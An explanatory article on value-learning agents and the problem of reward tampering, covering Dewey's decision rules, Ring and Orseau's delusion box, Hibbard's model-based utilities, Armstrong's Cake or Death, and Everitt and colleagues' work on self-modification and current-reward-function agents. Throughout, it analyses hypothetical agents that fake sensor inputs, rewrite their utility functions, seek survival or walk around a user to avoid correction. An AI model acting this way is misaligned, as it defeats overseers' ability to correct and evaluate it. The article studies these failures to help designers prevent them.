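# Value-learning agents: designing an AI whose goal is a utility function it has yet to learn

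## What a value-learning agent is and why it was proposed

A value-learning agent is an artificial agent that starts out uncertain about its own goal. It has many candidate goals, each a rule that scores how events turn out, and it weights each candidate by how probable it is given what the agent has done and observed. It then takes the action with the highest weighted score. Daniel Dewey proposed the design in *Learning What to Value*, a paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (2011). He worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a San Francisco research group that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

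The case for having an agent learn its values starts with how hard they are to program. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, notes that coding values directly into an agent always risks mistakes with severe consequences, and he compares value learning to the way children acquire values. An agent that is still learning could, in principle, accept a correction from its principal, the person or group whose values it ought to serve. But a goal that depends on evidence can also give the agent a reason to interfere with the evidence or with the people who supply it. Much of the later work on value learning is about which designs stay open to new values and which give the agent a reason to interfere.

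### Histories, utilities and evidence

In each cycle, an agent performs an action and then receives an observation from its environment, such as a camera image or a message. The sequence of all actions and observations up to some time is the interaction history. In the abstract, an agent is a function from the history so far to the next action. Dewey adds the idea of an agent implementation, which is the physical machine that runs this function. The machine is part of the world it acts on, so events in that world, including its own actions, can damage or alter it.

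A utility function assigns a number to each outcome or complete history, and higher numbers are better. Several of the works discussed below call it a reward function. An agent rarely knows what will follow from an action, so it calculates the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The agent revises its probabilities through Bayesian updating. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by how likely that hypothesis made the new evidence, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

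The LessWrong post *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The numbers used here are illustrative. One candidate utility function, $U_{home}$, assigns 1 to any history in which the sandwich reaches the home and 0 to any other. $U_{work}$ does the same for the office. The drone initially assigns each function a probability of 0.5. It can message the customer to ask, which lowers utility by 0.1 under either function because the sandwich cools, and customers answer correctly nine times in ten.

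Suppose the answer is "home". The drone computes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for $U_{home}$ and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for $U_{work}$, which rescale to 0.9 and 0.1. Flying home without asking has an expected utility of 0.5. Asking first and then following the answer has an expected utility of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the drone should ask.

### Dewey's three decision rules

Here $h$ is a complete history that runs to the agent's last cycle $m$, $h_{<k}$ is the part before cycle $k$, and $y_k$ is the action in cycle $k$. Each rule picks the $y_k$ that maximizes the expression in the right-hand column.

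| Agent | What the choice of $y_k$ maximizes |
|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | $\sum_h (r_k + \dots + r_m)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}\, y_k)$ |
| Observation-utility maximizer | $\sum_h U(h)\, P(h \mid h_{<k}\, y_k)$ |
| Value-learning agent | $\sum_h P_1(h \mid h_{<k}\, y_k) \sum_U U(h)\, P_2(U \mid h)$ |

The sum over $h$ covers every complete history that begins with what has already happened and continues with $y_k$. $P$ (or $P_1$) is the probability of each history given this beginning.

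**Maximizing reward.** A reward-maximizing agent receives a number, the reward $r$, in each observation and maximizes the expected total from now until the last cycle. Dewey simplified this rule from AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones exponentially more weight, and maximizes expected total reward averaged over all of them. No computer can carry out this calculation, but it sets an upper bound on what a reward maximizer could achieve.

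Dewey replaced AIXI's particular weighting with an unspecified "appropriate distribution". He also had the agent predict its own later decisions the same way it predicts the rest of the world. AIXI's equations instead assume that the agent will keep maximizing reward in every future cycle, which is not guaranteed for a physical machine.

Dewey argues that a reward maximizer learns only what brings reward. Reward remains its final goal, and whatever people want is at most a means to it. Since human goals do not naturally produce reward, the makers have to engineer the agent's surroundings so that reward arrives only when people get what they want. An agent able to break that link can gain reward by doing so. A reward maximizer can still look like a value learner, because it can seem to start with no goal of its own and pick one up from its surroundings. *From AGI to ASI*, for example, describes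 AIXI as highly uncertain at first about the true reward function.

As the machine becomes more capable, it becomes more useful, but the link between its reward and our goals becomes less secure. Dewey expected that no amount of careful engineering would preserve that link through I. J. Good's "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves repeatedly. He wrote that an agent with goals unlike ours "will work at cross-purposes to us in many cases". The machine would not fall idle after seizing its reward, as a person on drugs might, because future reward would still depend on its survival. It would go on gathering energy, space and protection from interference. This argument applies to agents that actually choose their actions to maximize reward. Whether training a system with rewards produces such an agent is a separate question.

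Under the second rule, the agent maximizes a fixed utility function, $U(h)$, instead of the reward total, an idea Dewey took from Nick Hay's *Optimal Agents* (2007). The reward total uses only one number from each observation, while $U$ can use everything in the history. A well-made $U$ uses the history to estimate how probable different states of the world are, allowing for unreliable sensors and inferring distant events from local signs, and then averages the utilities of those states.

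*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) works out the same substitution in full for AIXI. Reward maximization is the special case in which $U$ is the sum of the (discounted) rewards. For some utility functions no best policy exists, so the theory requires $U$ to be continuous, which roughly means that two histories that agree for a very long time must receive nearly equal utilities.

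Dewey argued that, with the right $U$, a more intelligent agent would be good for its makers, provided they do not later stop wanting the goals in $U$. The rule does not allow for such a change, and someone has to write down all of $U$ before the agent starts.

**Maximizing over many candidates.** Under the third rule, the designer supplies a pool of candidate utility functions instead of a finished $U$, and a learning process, $P_2(U \mid h)$, that assigns each candidate a probability given any complete history $h$. For every possible future, the agent computes its utility under each candidate, weights that utility by the probability the candidate would have given that future, and adds the results.

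A value-learning agent can use reward as evidence about the utility function it is trying to learn, rather than as the goal itself, as a reward maximizer does. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a chess agent that does not know at first which board positions are good and learns about the true utility function from the rewards it receives.

The drone example shows why the weights in the third rule depend on the complete future history. Under today's equal weights, a delivery to either address is worth 0.5, so asking would only lower the score by 0.1. Asking scores 0.8 only if the drone evaluates the plan with the weights it will have after the reply. *Value learners and wireheading* acknowledges that this may look risky, since an agent that scores plans by its later weights might try to manipulate those weights.

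According to the same post, the third rule is closer to the second than it appears. The inner sum, $\sum_U U(h)\,P_2(U \mid h)$, is a single number that depends only on $h$, so it is itself a utility function on histories. A value-learning agent is thus an observation-utility maximizer with a composite $U$. The designer's job changes from stating the goal to stating what would count as evidence for a goal. Dewey called that job "crucial and non-trivial" and did not present the framework as a full design for a safe agent.

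### Three claims

Dewey makes three claims about how these agents would behave, all of them in footnotes.

- **An observation-utility maximizer will not rewrite its utility function.** It may well be able to. But it scores the plan of rewriting $U$ by the $U$ it has now, and a future in which some other function directs the machine is unlikely to score well on that basis. Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier studied agents that can modify their own code. Bill Hibbard reports his conclusion that they would not adopt a utility function incompatible with their current one.
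- **It will not fool its own sensors.** Tampering leaves traces in the interaction history. A properly designed $U$ takes those traces into account and treats the observations that follow as unreliable, so the tampering earns nothing. A great deal rests here on the words "properly designed".
- **A value-learning agent cannot purposefully raise or lower the probability of any utility function**, as long as its probabilities obey the axioms of probability. If the claim holds, the agent cannot drift towards goals that happen to be easy to satisfy.

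Dewey states the third claim in one sentence without proof, but the drone example suggests his reasoning. Half the time the reply is "home" and the probability of $U_{home}$ rises to 0.9. The other half of the time, it falls to 0.1. The average is still 0.5, so the drone can expect to know more after asking but cannot expect to end up favouring "home".

Readers at the time took the paper mostly as a warning. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) grouped it with work by Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau, and concluded from both that agents will behave in ways their designers did not foresee or want. Ring and Orseau had described a "delusion box" that lets an agent choose its own observations.

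### Reward tampering and causal influence diagrams

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines reward tampering as an agent's improper influence on the process that evaluates it, whether on the evaluating function, the feedback that trains that function, or the function's input. In one hypothetical example, an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer writes its own update, which makes its utility function always return the maximum. In another, a self-driving car uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination, then stops driving. This is input tampering, because it corrupts the observations on which the evaluation is based. By this definition, an agent that exploits a badly written function without interfering with the evaluation process is not tampering. The distinction depends on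 what the designers assumed about the process, so an auditor cannot tell the two apart from the agent's behaviour alone.

Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to work out whether a design gives an agent a reason to tamper. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, circles for chance events, and diamonds for the utilities whose expected sum the agent maximizes. A solid arrow means that one thing can causally affect another, and a dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it makes that decision. A reader can use the diagram to look for instrumental goals, which are things an agent seeks because they help with what it ultimately values. Influencing a node can be an instrumental goal only if the node lies on a directed path from a decision to a utility. If every path from the node to a utility runs through the agent's own later actions, the only reason to influence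 the node is to make it more informative about something else.

In the drone's diagram, the customer's location is a circle with arrows to the reply and to the utility. No arrow leads from a decision to the location, so moving the customer cannot be an instrumental goal. The decision to ask can affect the reply, but the reply can affect the utility only through the drone's choice of destination. The drone therefore has a reason to make the reply more accurate but no reason to push it towards "home". If its makers rewarded the drone for the reply itself, an arrow would run straight from the reply to the utility, and the drone could then have a reason to influence what the customer says. Everitt and colleagues stress that a diagram can only rule out instrumental goals, because a path shows that an influence is possible, not that it exists. Each missing arrow is also an assumption, so if the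 drone could lure its customer home, the diagram would need an arrow from a decision to the customer's location.

An auditor reviewing such a design needs answers to three questions. Does the agent accept correction when its principal revises the values it should serve, or does it gain by preventing the revision? Can it gain by steering what it learns, so that a more convenient utility function seems probable? And can it gain by corrupting its observations, so that its history scores well while the actual state of the world does not?

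## Choosing what the utility function looks at

A designer first has to decide what the utility function takes as input. It could be the latest observation, the whole interaction history, or a model of the world the agent builds from that history. The choice affects whether an agent can raise its score by corrupting its own sensors. Dewey claimed that a properly designed observation-utility maximizer gains nothing from such tampering, because the tampering shows in its history.

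Suppose the sandwich drone photographs the customer's doorstep after each flight, and eight flights in ten succeed (the numbers are again illustrative). It could also stay at the depot and tape a picture of a delivered sandwich over its lens. If $U$ is 1 whenever the latest photograph shows a sandwich on the doorstep, flying scores 0.8 and taping scores 1, so the drone tapes its lens. If $U$ is instead the probability, given every action and observation so far, that the sandwich is really there, a history in which the drone taped its lens and never took off scores close to 0, whatever the photograph shows. Flying still scores about 0.8.

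Dewey's claim holds here only because someone wrote a $U$ that counts a photograph as worthless if there is tape on the lens. Suppose the drone can also send its camera a maintenance command that replays a stored image, and whoever wrote $U$ didn't know about this command. The history contains the command, but $U$ still scores the image as genuine and gives a utility of almost 1, so the claim fails. It would also fail if the drone could swap the image without leaving a trace in its history.

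### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), built a general model of sensor tampering. A "delusion box" sits between the environment and the agent, and it can change each observation before the agent receives it. At first the box passes everything through unchanged. But each of the agent's actions has two parts, an ordinary action and a program for the box, so the agent can make the box output any observation. The agent does not know at the start that the box exists, but Ring and Orseau assume that it has explored enough to assign a high probability, $P(DB)$, to the box's existence.

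They compared four agents.

| Agent | Utility in each cycle | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer | The reward in the latest observation | Yes, to receive the maximum reward every time |
| Goal-seeking | 1 when the observations so far meet the goal, otherwise 0 | Yes, to fake the shortest sequence that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 when it predicts the next observation correctly, otherwise 0 | Yes, to make its observations easy to predict |
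| Knowledge-seeking | Higher when the history rules out more possible environments | Not consistently, because the box returns only what the agent put into it |

For the reward maximizer, let rewards run from 0 to 1 and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without the box. Using the box is worth at least $P(DB)$, because the reward is 1 if the box exists. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P(DB)\,\bar r + 1 - P(DB)$, which assumes full reward in any world without the box. The first bound exceeds the second when $P(DB) > 1/(2-\bar r)$. An agent that expects an average of 0.5 will therefore use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. For an agent that expects 0.9, the threshold is about 91%.

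The goal-seeking agent will use the box at a much lower $P(DB)$, because its utility halves with each cycle of delay and the box offers a shortcut. If reaching the goal honestly would take ten cycles and a sequence of four faked observations would also satisfy it, using the box has the higher expected utility whenever $P(DB)$ exceeds $2^{4-10}$, or 1 in 64.

The goal-seeking agent is the most instructive of Ring and Orseau's four for Dewey's claim. Its utility function covers the whole sequence of observations, yet the agent still uses the box. The sequence omits the agent's own actions, including the program it sent to the box, so a faked success and a real one receive the same score. Dewey's $U(h)$ takes actions as well as observations, so none of the four agents refutes his claim. But the goal-seeking agent shows that a longer record doesn't stop an agent from using the box if the record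 omits the agent's actions.

A reward maximizer can use the delusion box to replace only its reward and leave the rest of each observation intact, so it stays well informed about the world while it deludes itself. Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's code. In a simplified case where the only alternative program earns no reward, the best reward maximizer behaves exactly like an agent whose sole goal is to keep its code unchanged. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents face a harder choice, because using the box means giving up accurate observations that they may need to survive.

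Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments", and mostly avoid the word "theorem". Their statement about the knowledge-seeking agent covers only an ideal version that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave similarly. A knowledge-seeking agent would also be of little use to most designers, who want a machine to do something other than gather information.

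### Scoring a model of the world

In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard replies with the example of his dogs. He could neither see nor hear them as he wrote, but he was confident they were resting in the kitchen, and he cared whether they were happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, which he had inferred from past observations. He could also watch a film without being deceived, because what he saw changed only his model of a make-believe world. He proposed to build agents the same way, in two steps.

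First, the agent infers a model of its environment. Among all the programs $q$ that could have produced its history, it picks the one that best combines a good fit with a high prior probability $\rho(q)$, which favours short programs:

$$q_0 = \arg\max_q P(h \mid q)\,\rho(q)$$

Second, it computes utility from the model. The model has internal states that the agent may never observe directly. Writing $z$ for a possible history of those states, the utility of $h$ is

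$$u(h) = \sum_z P(z \mid h, q_0)\, u_{q_0}(h, z)$$

Hibbard illustrates this with an environment of three true-or-false variables, $s$, $r$ and $v$. In every cycle, $r$ takes the previous value of $s$, and $v$ takes the previous value of $r$. The new $s$ is true if exactly one of $r$ and $v$ was true, and false otherwise, but this result is flipped 1% of the time. The agent gets readings of $s$ and $v$ but never of $r$. Its delusion box is a switch that replaces both readings with values it chooses. Its utility is 1 in any cycle where one of its action variables matches $r$, and 0 otherwise.

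With the switch off, the agent reads $s$, so it knows exactly what $r$ will be in the next cycle and can score 1 every time. With the switch on, it can fake the readings, but this does not change $r$, and the agent has to work out $r$ from what it saw earlier. Under the rules above, it is certain of $r$ in the first blind cycle, 99% sure in the second and third, and about 98% sure in the fourth. In the long run its guesses would be no better than tossing a coin. The agent leaves the switch off because its utility depends on estimating $r$ accurately, which requires genuine readings.

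The argument has a gap when the environment is fully predictable. Without the 1% chance of error, an agent that had learned the cycle could predict $r$ forever without observing the environment, so it would neither gain nor lose anything by using the delusion box. Hibbard also acknowledges that he demonstrates his approach with examples and does not prove it for a broad class of agents.

The greater difficulty is that the designer has to write the utility function before the agent has learned its model. The function must therefore include a description that the agent can later match to something in the model. In both readings of the example, the description is "the environment variable that is not observed", and it works because exactly one variable fits. If none or several had fitted, the agent would have failed or kept searching. For a real agent, the description might concern the health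 of a particular person, John Smith, and would need enough detail to identify him. If the designer knows nothing about the environment, they cannot write such a function.

A short note on the same proposal, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, accepts that the agent needs an accurate model, but replies that an agent with an inaccurate one will have much simpler failures anyway, like a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer. ("Wireheading" refers to rats that neglected food to stimulate their own brains through a wire.) That is a fair answer about crude errors, but an agent with an excellent model can still match a description to the wrong part of it. If the agent matched the description of John Smith's health to his medical records, it could score well by editing the records, and its accurate model would help it do so.

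*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* restates Hibbard's argument in general form. An agent that maximizes a utility function of the world's state has no reason to corrupt a reward signal, because its formula doesn't contain one. But the world's state includes the agent's sensors, and some utility functions endorse self-delusion by giving corrupted sensors a high score. A value-learning agent may have such a function in its pool. Suppose the drone gives a weight of 0.7 to a function that scores where the sandwich really is and 0.3 to one that scores what the camera shows, and that the weights stay fixed. Faking the photograph has an expected utility of 0.3. An honest flight satisfies both functions if it succeeds, so its expected utility equals its chance of success. The drone therefore flies in good weather, when that chance is 0.8, but fakes the photograph in a storm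 that cuts the chance to 0.2, even though it thinks the bad function is probably wrong.

### Input tampering and fake diamonds

Everitt and colleagues note that Hibbard solved the delusion-box problem only in specific cases, and they set out to state the assumptions behind each solution. A utility function relies on a relationship between the observations it receives and the features of the world that matter for the task. This relationship normally varies somewhat, as when a robot turns its head. Input tampering occurs when the agent pushes it outside the range the designers intended. Only the relevant features count, so taping a picture to the camera lens is tampering if the camera no longer shows whether the sandwich has arrived, even though it still accurately shows what is in front of it.

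In one example, an agent in a small grid should push a diamond into a goal area. The agent sees only four nearby tiles, and its reward is the number of diamonds in its most recent view of the goal area. By stepping on a special tile, it can add a fake diamond to its view. The fake stays in place as the agent moves, like a picture stuck to a camera lens. Trying to add a fifth fake removes them all. The agent collects the most reward by filling all four positions with fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area, without moving the real diamond.

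If an agent and its utility function share a camera, tampering with it also corrupts the view the agent needs to navigate, which gives the agent some reason to keep the view accurate. Giving the utility function its own camera removes that reason, because the agent could then block that camera and still see where it is going. A separate camera may therefore be less safe than an auditor would expect.

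**Scoring the whole history.** One solution is to have the utility function score the full record of actions and observations, which Everitt and colleagues call a history-based reward and identify with Dewey's observation-utility maximization. Their Claim 7 is that some history-based function avoids input tampering if some deterministic policy (a fixed rule that gives one action for each history) reliably performs the task. The function rewards the agent only while its recorded actions match the policy. In the grid, it would reward only an agent that moves up once, heads right and then stays put. A detour to the special tile would end the rewards, no matter how many diamonds appeared in view.

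The claim establishes that such a function exists, but this has limited practical use because anyone who could write the function could more easily program the policy itself. A useful function would detect when the task is complete and leave the agent to find an efficient way to do it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this is hard when the agent can influence the function's inputs. If the environment is random or unfamiliar, the observations typically also have to contain some information about the task, or no policy could perform it reliably. A history-based function also cannot penalize an agent that has already replaced it with another.

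### Every agent fits the form

Dewey used almost the same construction to prove that every agent fits the observation-utility form. Take any agent $A$, and write $A(h_{<n})$ for the action it chooses in cycle $n$ after the history $h_{<n}$. Define

$$U_A(h) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y_n = A(h_{<n}) \text{ in every cycle } n \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An observation-utility maximizer with this function behaves exactly like $A$, because it scores 1 if it does what $A$ would do in every cycle and 0 if it ever deviates.

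The proof works only because $U$ takes the whole history as its input. Suppose an agent always takes the first of two items on offer, and may be offered "apple or banana", "banana or cherry" or "cherry or apple". No utility function on the fruit alone can explain its choices, because the apple would have to score above the banana, the banana above the cherry and the cherry above the apple. A function on histories can explain them because it scores each offer together with the response.

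The construction shows that the observation-utility form rules nothing out, even though it can reasonably be called empty, since computing $U_A$ means running $A$ and then assigning a 1 to whatever $A$ chose. If $A$ is a reward maximizer that spends its life in the delusion box, there is an observation-utility maximizer that does the same and gets maximum utility for it. Dewey similarly concluded that he could describe behaviour characteristic of reward maximizers but not of observation-utility maximizers, because the second group includes every agent.

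His claim about sensors is therefore best read as a requirement on $U$. Safety depends entirely on the particular $U$, not on its form, and that $U$ must already contain a rule for discounting corrupted evidence. The same is true of a value-learning agent, because its weighted pool of candidate utility functions amounts to a single $U$ on histories. The designer must still supply the rule, since an agent without it may learn from corrupted evidence.

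### Scoring the agent's beliefs

In Everitt and colleagues' version of Hibbard's idea, called belief-based rewards, the utility function takes the agent's belief state as its input, so the designer doesn't have to write a function on raw histories. An agent that plans ahead usually has a predictive model that summarizes the history in a belief state, which may be a list of probabilities for the possible states of the world or the internal state of a neural network. Observations affect the score only by changing what the agent believes.

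The meaning of a belief state depends on the model that produced it. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that the world is in state 1 rather than state 2. One model might encode this as (0.9, 0.1) and another as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that returns the first number would give 0.9 under one model and 0.1 under the other for the same belief. If tampering or further training switched the model from one encoding to the other, the function would reward the opposite behaviour.

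If the agent foresees that its later actions will follow a changed model, it may have a reason to preserve the present one (Claim 8), and so to resist further training. Designers can instead have it plan as if its current model would choose all its future actions. If it also does not expect to treat later models as information about the world, it has no instrumental goal to influence the model (Claim 9). Both claims assume that the utility function stays fixed and that the model is private, meaning that the model and its beliefs affect the world only through the agent's actions.

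Claim 9 solves input tampering only if two more conditions hold. One is that the utility function interprets belief states correctly. Otherwise, the agent can seek out belief states that the function misinterprets. Correct interpretation may be hard to achieve when the model is a neural network whose internal states are opaque to its designers. It is possible in principle because the model is stable under Claim 9, so a given belief state keeps its meaning.

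Belief states also have to represent progress on the task. They cannot contain more information than the history they summarize, and training a model to predict observations does not push it to track anything that will never affect them. In the grid, the real diamond does affect observations, because the agent starts with a clear lens and can clear it again later. To predict what it would see after clearing the lens, the model has to keep track of the real diamond. If the fakes were permanent and covered the whole view, this training would not push the model to track it.

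### Checks for an auditor

An auditor should check whether the history always reveals tampering, because no $U$ can discount evidence based on an event the history doesn't record. The history needs to include everything the agent does, including the commands it sends to its own sensors, since the goal-seeking agent fails because it lacks this information. The auditor should also look for anything that can alter a sensor without being recorded, whether or not the agent causes it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent with no incentive to corrupt its reward signal may still do so by accident, and that someone else may do it deliberately.

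The other check is whether $U$ can detect the tampering that does appear. This is easier to test because $U$ is a program that the auditor can run on any history, including invented ones. Everitt and colleagues observe that the link between the world and the sensors is much harder to probe, because its input is the state of the world. An auditor could write histories that contain each known method of tampering and compare their scores with those of honest attempts at the same task. The highest score among the histories with tampering matters more than the average, because if $U$ misses one method out of 50, a capable agent has a reason to use it, especially on a task where honest work often fails. If $U$ takes belief states as input, the auditor has to repeat the test whenever the predictive model changes.

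## Choosing which utility function judges future actions

Messaging the customer looked worthwhile to the sandwich drone only if the drone scored the plan with the weights it would have after the reply. A plan can be good by an agent's current values and bad by the values it will have when it acts, so the designer of any agent whose values may change has to specify which values it uses to score plans. An agent that uses its current values may resist learning new ones, while one that uses its later values may arrange to have values that are easy to satisfy.

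### Naive Cake or Death

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, illustrates the first danger with an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, a dilemma from an Eddie Izzard sketch. The agent can either bake one cake or cause three deaths. One candidate utility function, $u_c$, counts cakes and the other, $u_d$, counts deaths, and the agent gives each a probability of 0.5. Before acting, it can ask which function is correct. There is no penalty for asking, and the agent will fully believe the answer.

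If it doesn't ask, it will cause three deaths, because 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 is more than 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. If it asks, it will bake a cake if the answer is "cake" and cause three deaths if the answer is "death". It considers the two answers equally likely. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the weights it applies to those outcomes.

| Weights used | One cake after "cake" | Three deaths after "death" | Value of asking | Value of not asking |
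|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present weights | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Weights after the answer | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 | 1.5 |

If the agent judges its future actions by its present weights, it doesn't ask, because the answer might turn it into an agent that bakes a single cake, which is a poor use of its time by those weights. It would even give up as much as 0.5 in utility to block an answer that its programmers were about to send anyway. If it judges its future actions by the weights it will have after the answer, it would give up as much as 0.5 in utility to learn the answer.

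Armstrong calls the mistake in the first row the naive Cake or Death problem. The agent uses its current values to assess the actions of a future self that will have different ones. In his notation, the faulty rule weights each utility function $u$ by $P(C(u) \mid e, a)$, the probability that $u$ is correct given the evidence so far and the action. The sound rule uses $P(C(u) \mid w)$, the probability that $u$ is correct in the resulting world $w$. The formulas look almost identical, but only the second gives different weights after different answers. He warns that designers can easily make this mistake without realizing it.

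Dewey's rule takes its weights from the complete history, which includes the answer, so it also values asking at 2. Armstrong's narrower objection is that Dewey's rule gives the same weights to two worlds that differ only in something the agent cannot observe, because both produce the same history.

The agent's reluctance to learn doesn't depend on these particular numbers. When an answer would tell the agent only about values, the agent already knows which action scores highest by its present weights, so the answer can only lower that score or leave it unchanged. If the agent could cause just one death instead of three, asking and not asking would both be worth 0.5, so a test for this fault needs unequal options.

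An agent that uses the later weights may still have a reason to avoid learning. If it can predict the answer to a question, it may prefer not to ask. Armstrong calls this the sophisticated version of the problem.

### Agents that can rewrite themselves

An agent that can edit its own program can change its values directly. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an agent that plays chess by sending its moves as text. In each cycle it receives a reward between 0 and 1, which depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. Its utility function returns this reward. A bug in the interface also lets the agent send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

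In this model, each action combines an ordinary action in the world with a choice of the utility function, or the entire policy, that the agent will use in the next cycle. The agent can therefore rewrite itself in any way at any time. Whether it does depends on how it evaluates its plans.

| Agent | Utility function that scores a future cycle | Policy it expects to follow later | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
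|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one in force in that cycle | Either its present policy or the modified one | Encourages it | The agent cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The present one | Its present policy | None | The agent damages itself |
| Realistic | The present one | The modified policy | Discourages it | The agent resists modification |

The hedonistic chess agent sends the command. Its total utility is a discounted sum in which each cycle counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, so a utility of 1 in every cycle adds up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma$ = 0.9, the agent gets the maximum total of 10 whatever happens on the board. In the worst case, it then cares only about surviving to enjoy this score, and it could be hard to stop. In milder outcomes, it does not mind if someone shuts it down.

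The ignorant agent predicts that it will play equally well whether or not it sends the command. Both options therefore have the same value, so it may send the command. The same indifference could lead it to damage its own circuits.

The realistic agent doesn't send the command. It predicts that its future self would receive full utility for any move and would stop trying to win, which is a loss by its present utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal by its initial utility function, then every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by that function, at least in the situations it actually reaches. The agent may still modify itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. Its designers do not have to penalize self-modification, and such a penalty could also deter useful changes.

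Hibbard had already proved in *Model-based Utility Functions* that an agent would not choose to modify its utility function, but his agent modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases its expected utility. The 2016 theorem drops that condition and covers every optimal agent, however it chooses between equally good options. This matters because Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, which can ruin themselves when two options tie.

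The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, that neither its utilities nor its predictions about the world depend on which modifications it has made, and that it is perfectly rational. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that the guarantee fails for agents with bounded rationality. The theorem also does not rule out input tampering. A realistic chess agent would leave its utility function alone, but it might alter the chess program to report wins.

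The guarantee is also relative to the initial utility function. If the designers made a mistake in that function, a realistic agent will resist correction. Everitt and colleagues add that if learning works by replacing the initial utility function as evidence arrives, a realistic agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. Suppose, for example, that the cake agent's present utility function is the half-and-half mix and an answer is on its way. By that function, its future is worth 1 if it keeps its learning code and 1.5 if it deletes the code, ignores the answer and causes three deaths.

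### Current-reward-function optimization

An agent can score the future with its present utility function and still let people change that function. Everitt and colleagues explain how in their 2021 paper on reward tampering, under the name current-reward-function optimization. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world in cycle $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the parameters of the utility function in force in that cycle. In cycle $k$, the two kinds of agent choose actions to maximize the expected values of these sums:

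$$\text{standard: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward-function: } \sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

The only difference is the subscript on $\Theta$. A standard reward maximizer can raise its total by changing later parameters, but a current-reward-function agent cannot, because $\Theta_k$ was fixed before it chose its action. However, the current-reward-function agent must be able to run its utility function on imagined states, whereas a standard agent only has to receive the resulting numbers. The idea comes from Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying agents, which he called "Gödel machines".

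If someone changes the utility function, the agent may undo its earlier work. It might push rocks into a goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. Everitt and colleagues call this time-inconsistency (TI) and distinguish two kinds of agent by how they plan for it. A TI-considering agent, such as the realistic agent, predicts that its later actions will follow the later utility function. A TI-ignoring agent, such as the ignorant agent, plans as if all its future actions would follow its present function.

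They compare these agents in a small grid that contains rocks, a diamond, a goal area and a user. Two of the tiles control the agent's utility function, which in each cycle returns

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

Each time the agent steps on one of these tiles, the corresponding parameter switches between −1 and +1. When the agent steps on the user's tile, the user sets the diamond parameter to +1 and the rock parameter to −1, which is the intended goal. The function starts out rewarding rocks instead of diamonds, so two rocks in the goal area score +2 by the starting function and −2 by the intended one.

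- The standard reward maximizer makes sure that both parameters are +1, then collects rocks and diamonds alike.
- The TI-considering agent leaves the parameter tiles alone, walks around the user and gathers rocks. It predicts that after a correction it would gather diamonds, which its present function penalizes.
- The TI-ignoring agent has no reason to touch the parameters or to walk around the user. The user corrects its function as it passes, and it gathers diamonds.

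The TI-considering agent's causal influence diagram has a path that shows its reason to resist. Its first action can affect the later utility function, which affects its later action, and that action affects the state of the world and so the score. The TI-ignoring agent's diagram has no such path, because the agent plans its later action using its present utility function.

However, the TI-ignoring agent does not seek correction. It passes the user only because the user is in its way. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would have no reason to go there and would keep gathering rocks.

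Ignoring later changes also puts both the ignorant agent and the TI-ignoring agent at risk of damaging themselves. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter's *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* describes an experiment in a similar grid, where the utility function initially favoured diamonds and the agent could change it by pushing a word. There were more rocks than diamonds, so the standard agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. It received more reward than a current-reward-function agent but did much worse at collecting diamonds.

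The current-reward-function agent in this experiment learned separate estimates for rocks and diamonds and used whichever matched its current function. If it pushed the word by accident, it could switch to collecting rocks. The TI-considering agent is better at protecting its utility function from such accidents, but the TI-ignoring agent is better at letting the user change it, so a designer has to decide which matters more.

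Everitt and colleagues base these results on three assumptions about the utility function. It must be private, affecting the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that the agent will cooperate. The function must also be uninformative about how the world will change, or the agent might alter it to learn from the user's reaction. Finally, it must be state-based, so that the score for a cycle depends on the state of the world and not on which function is in force at the time.

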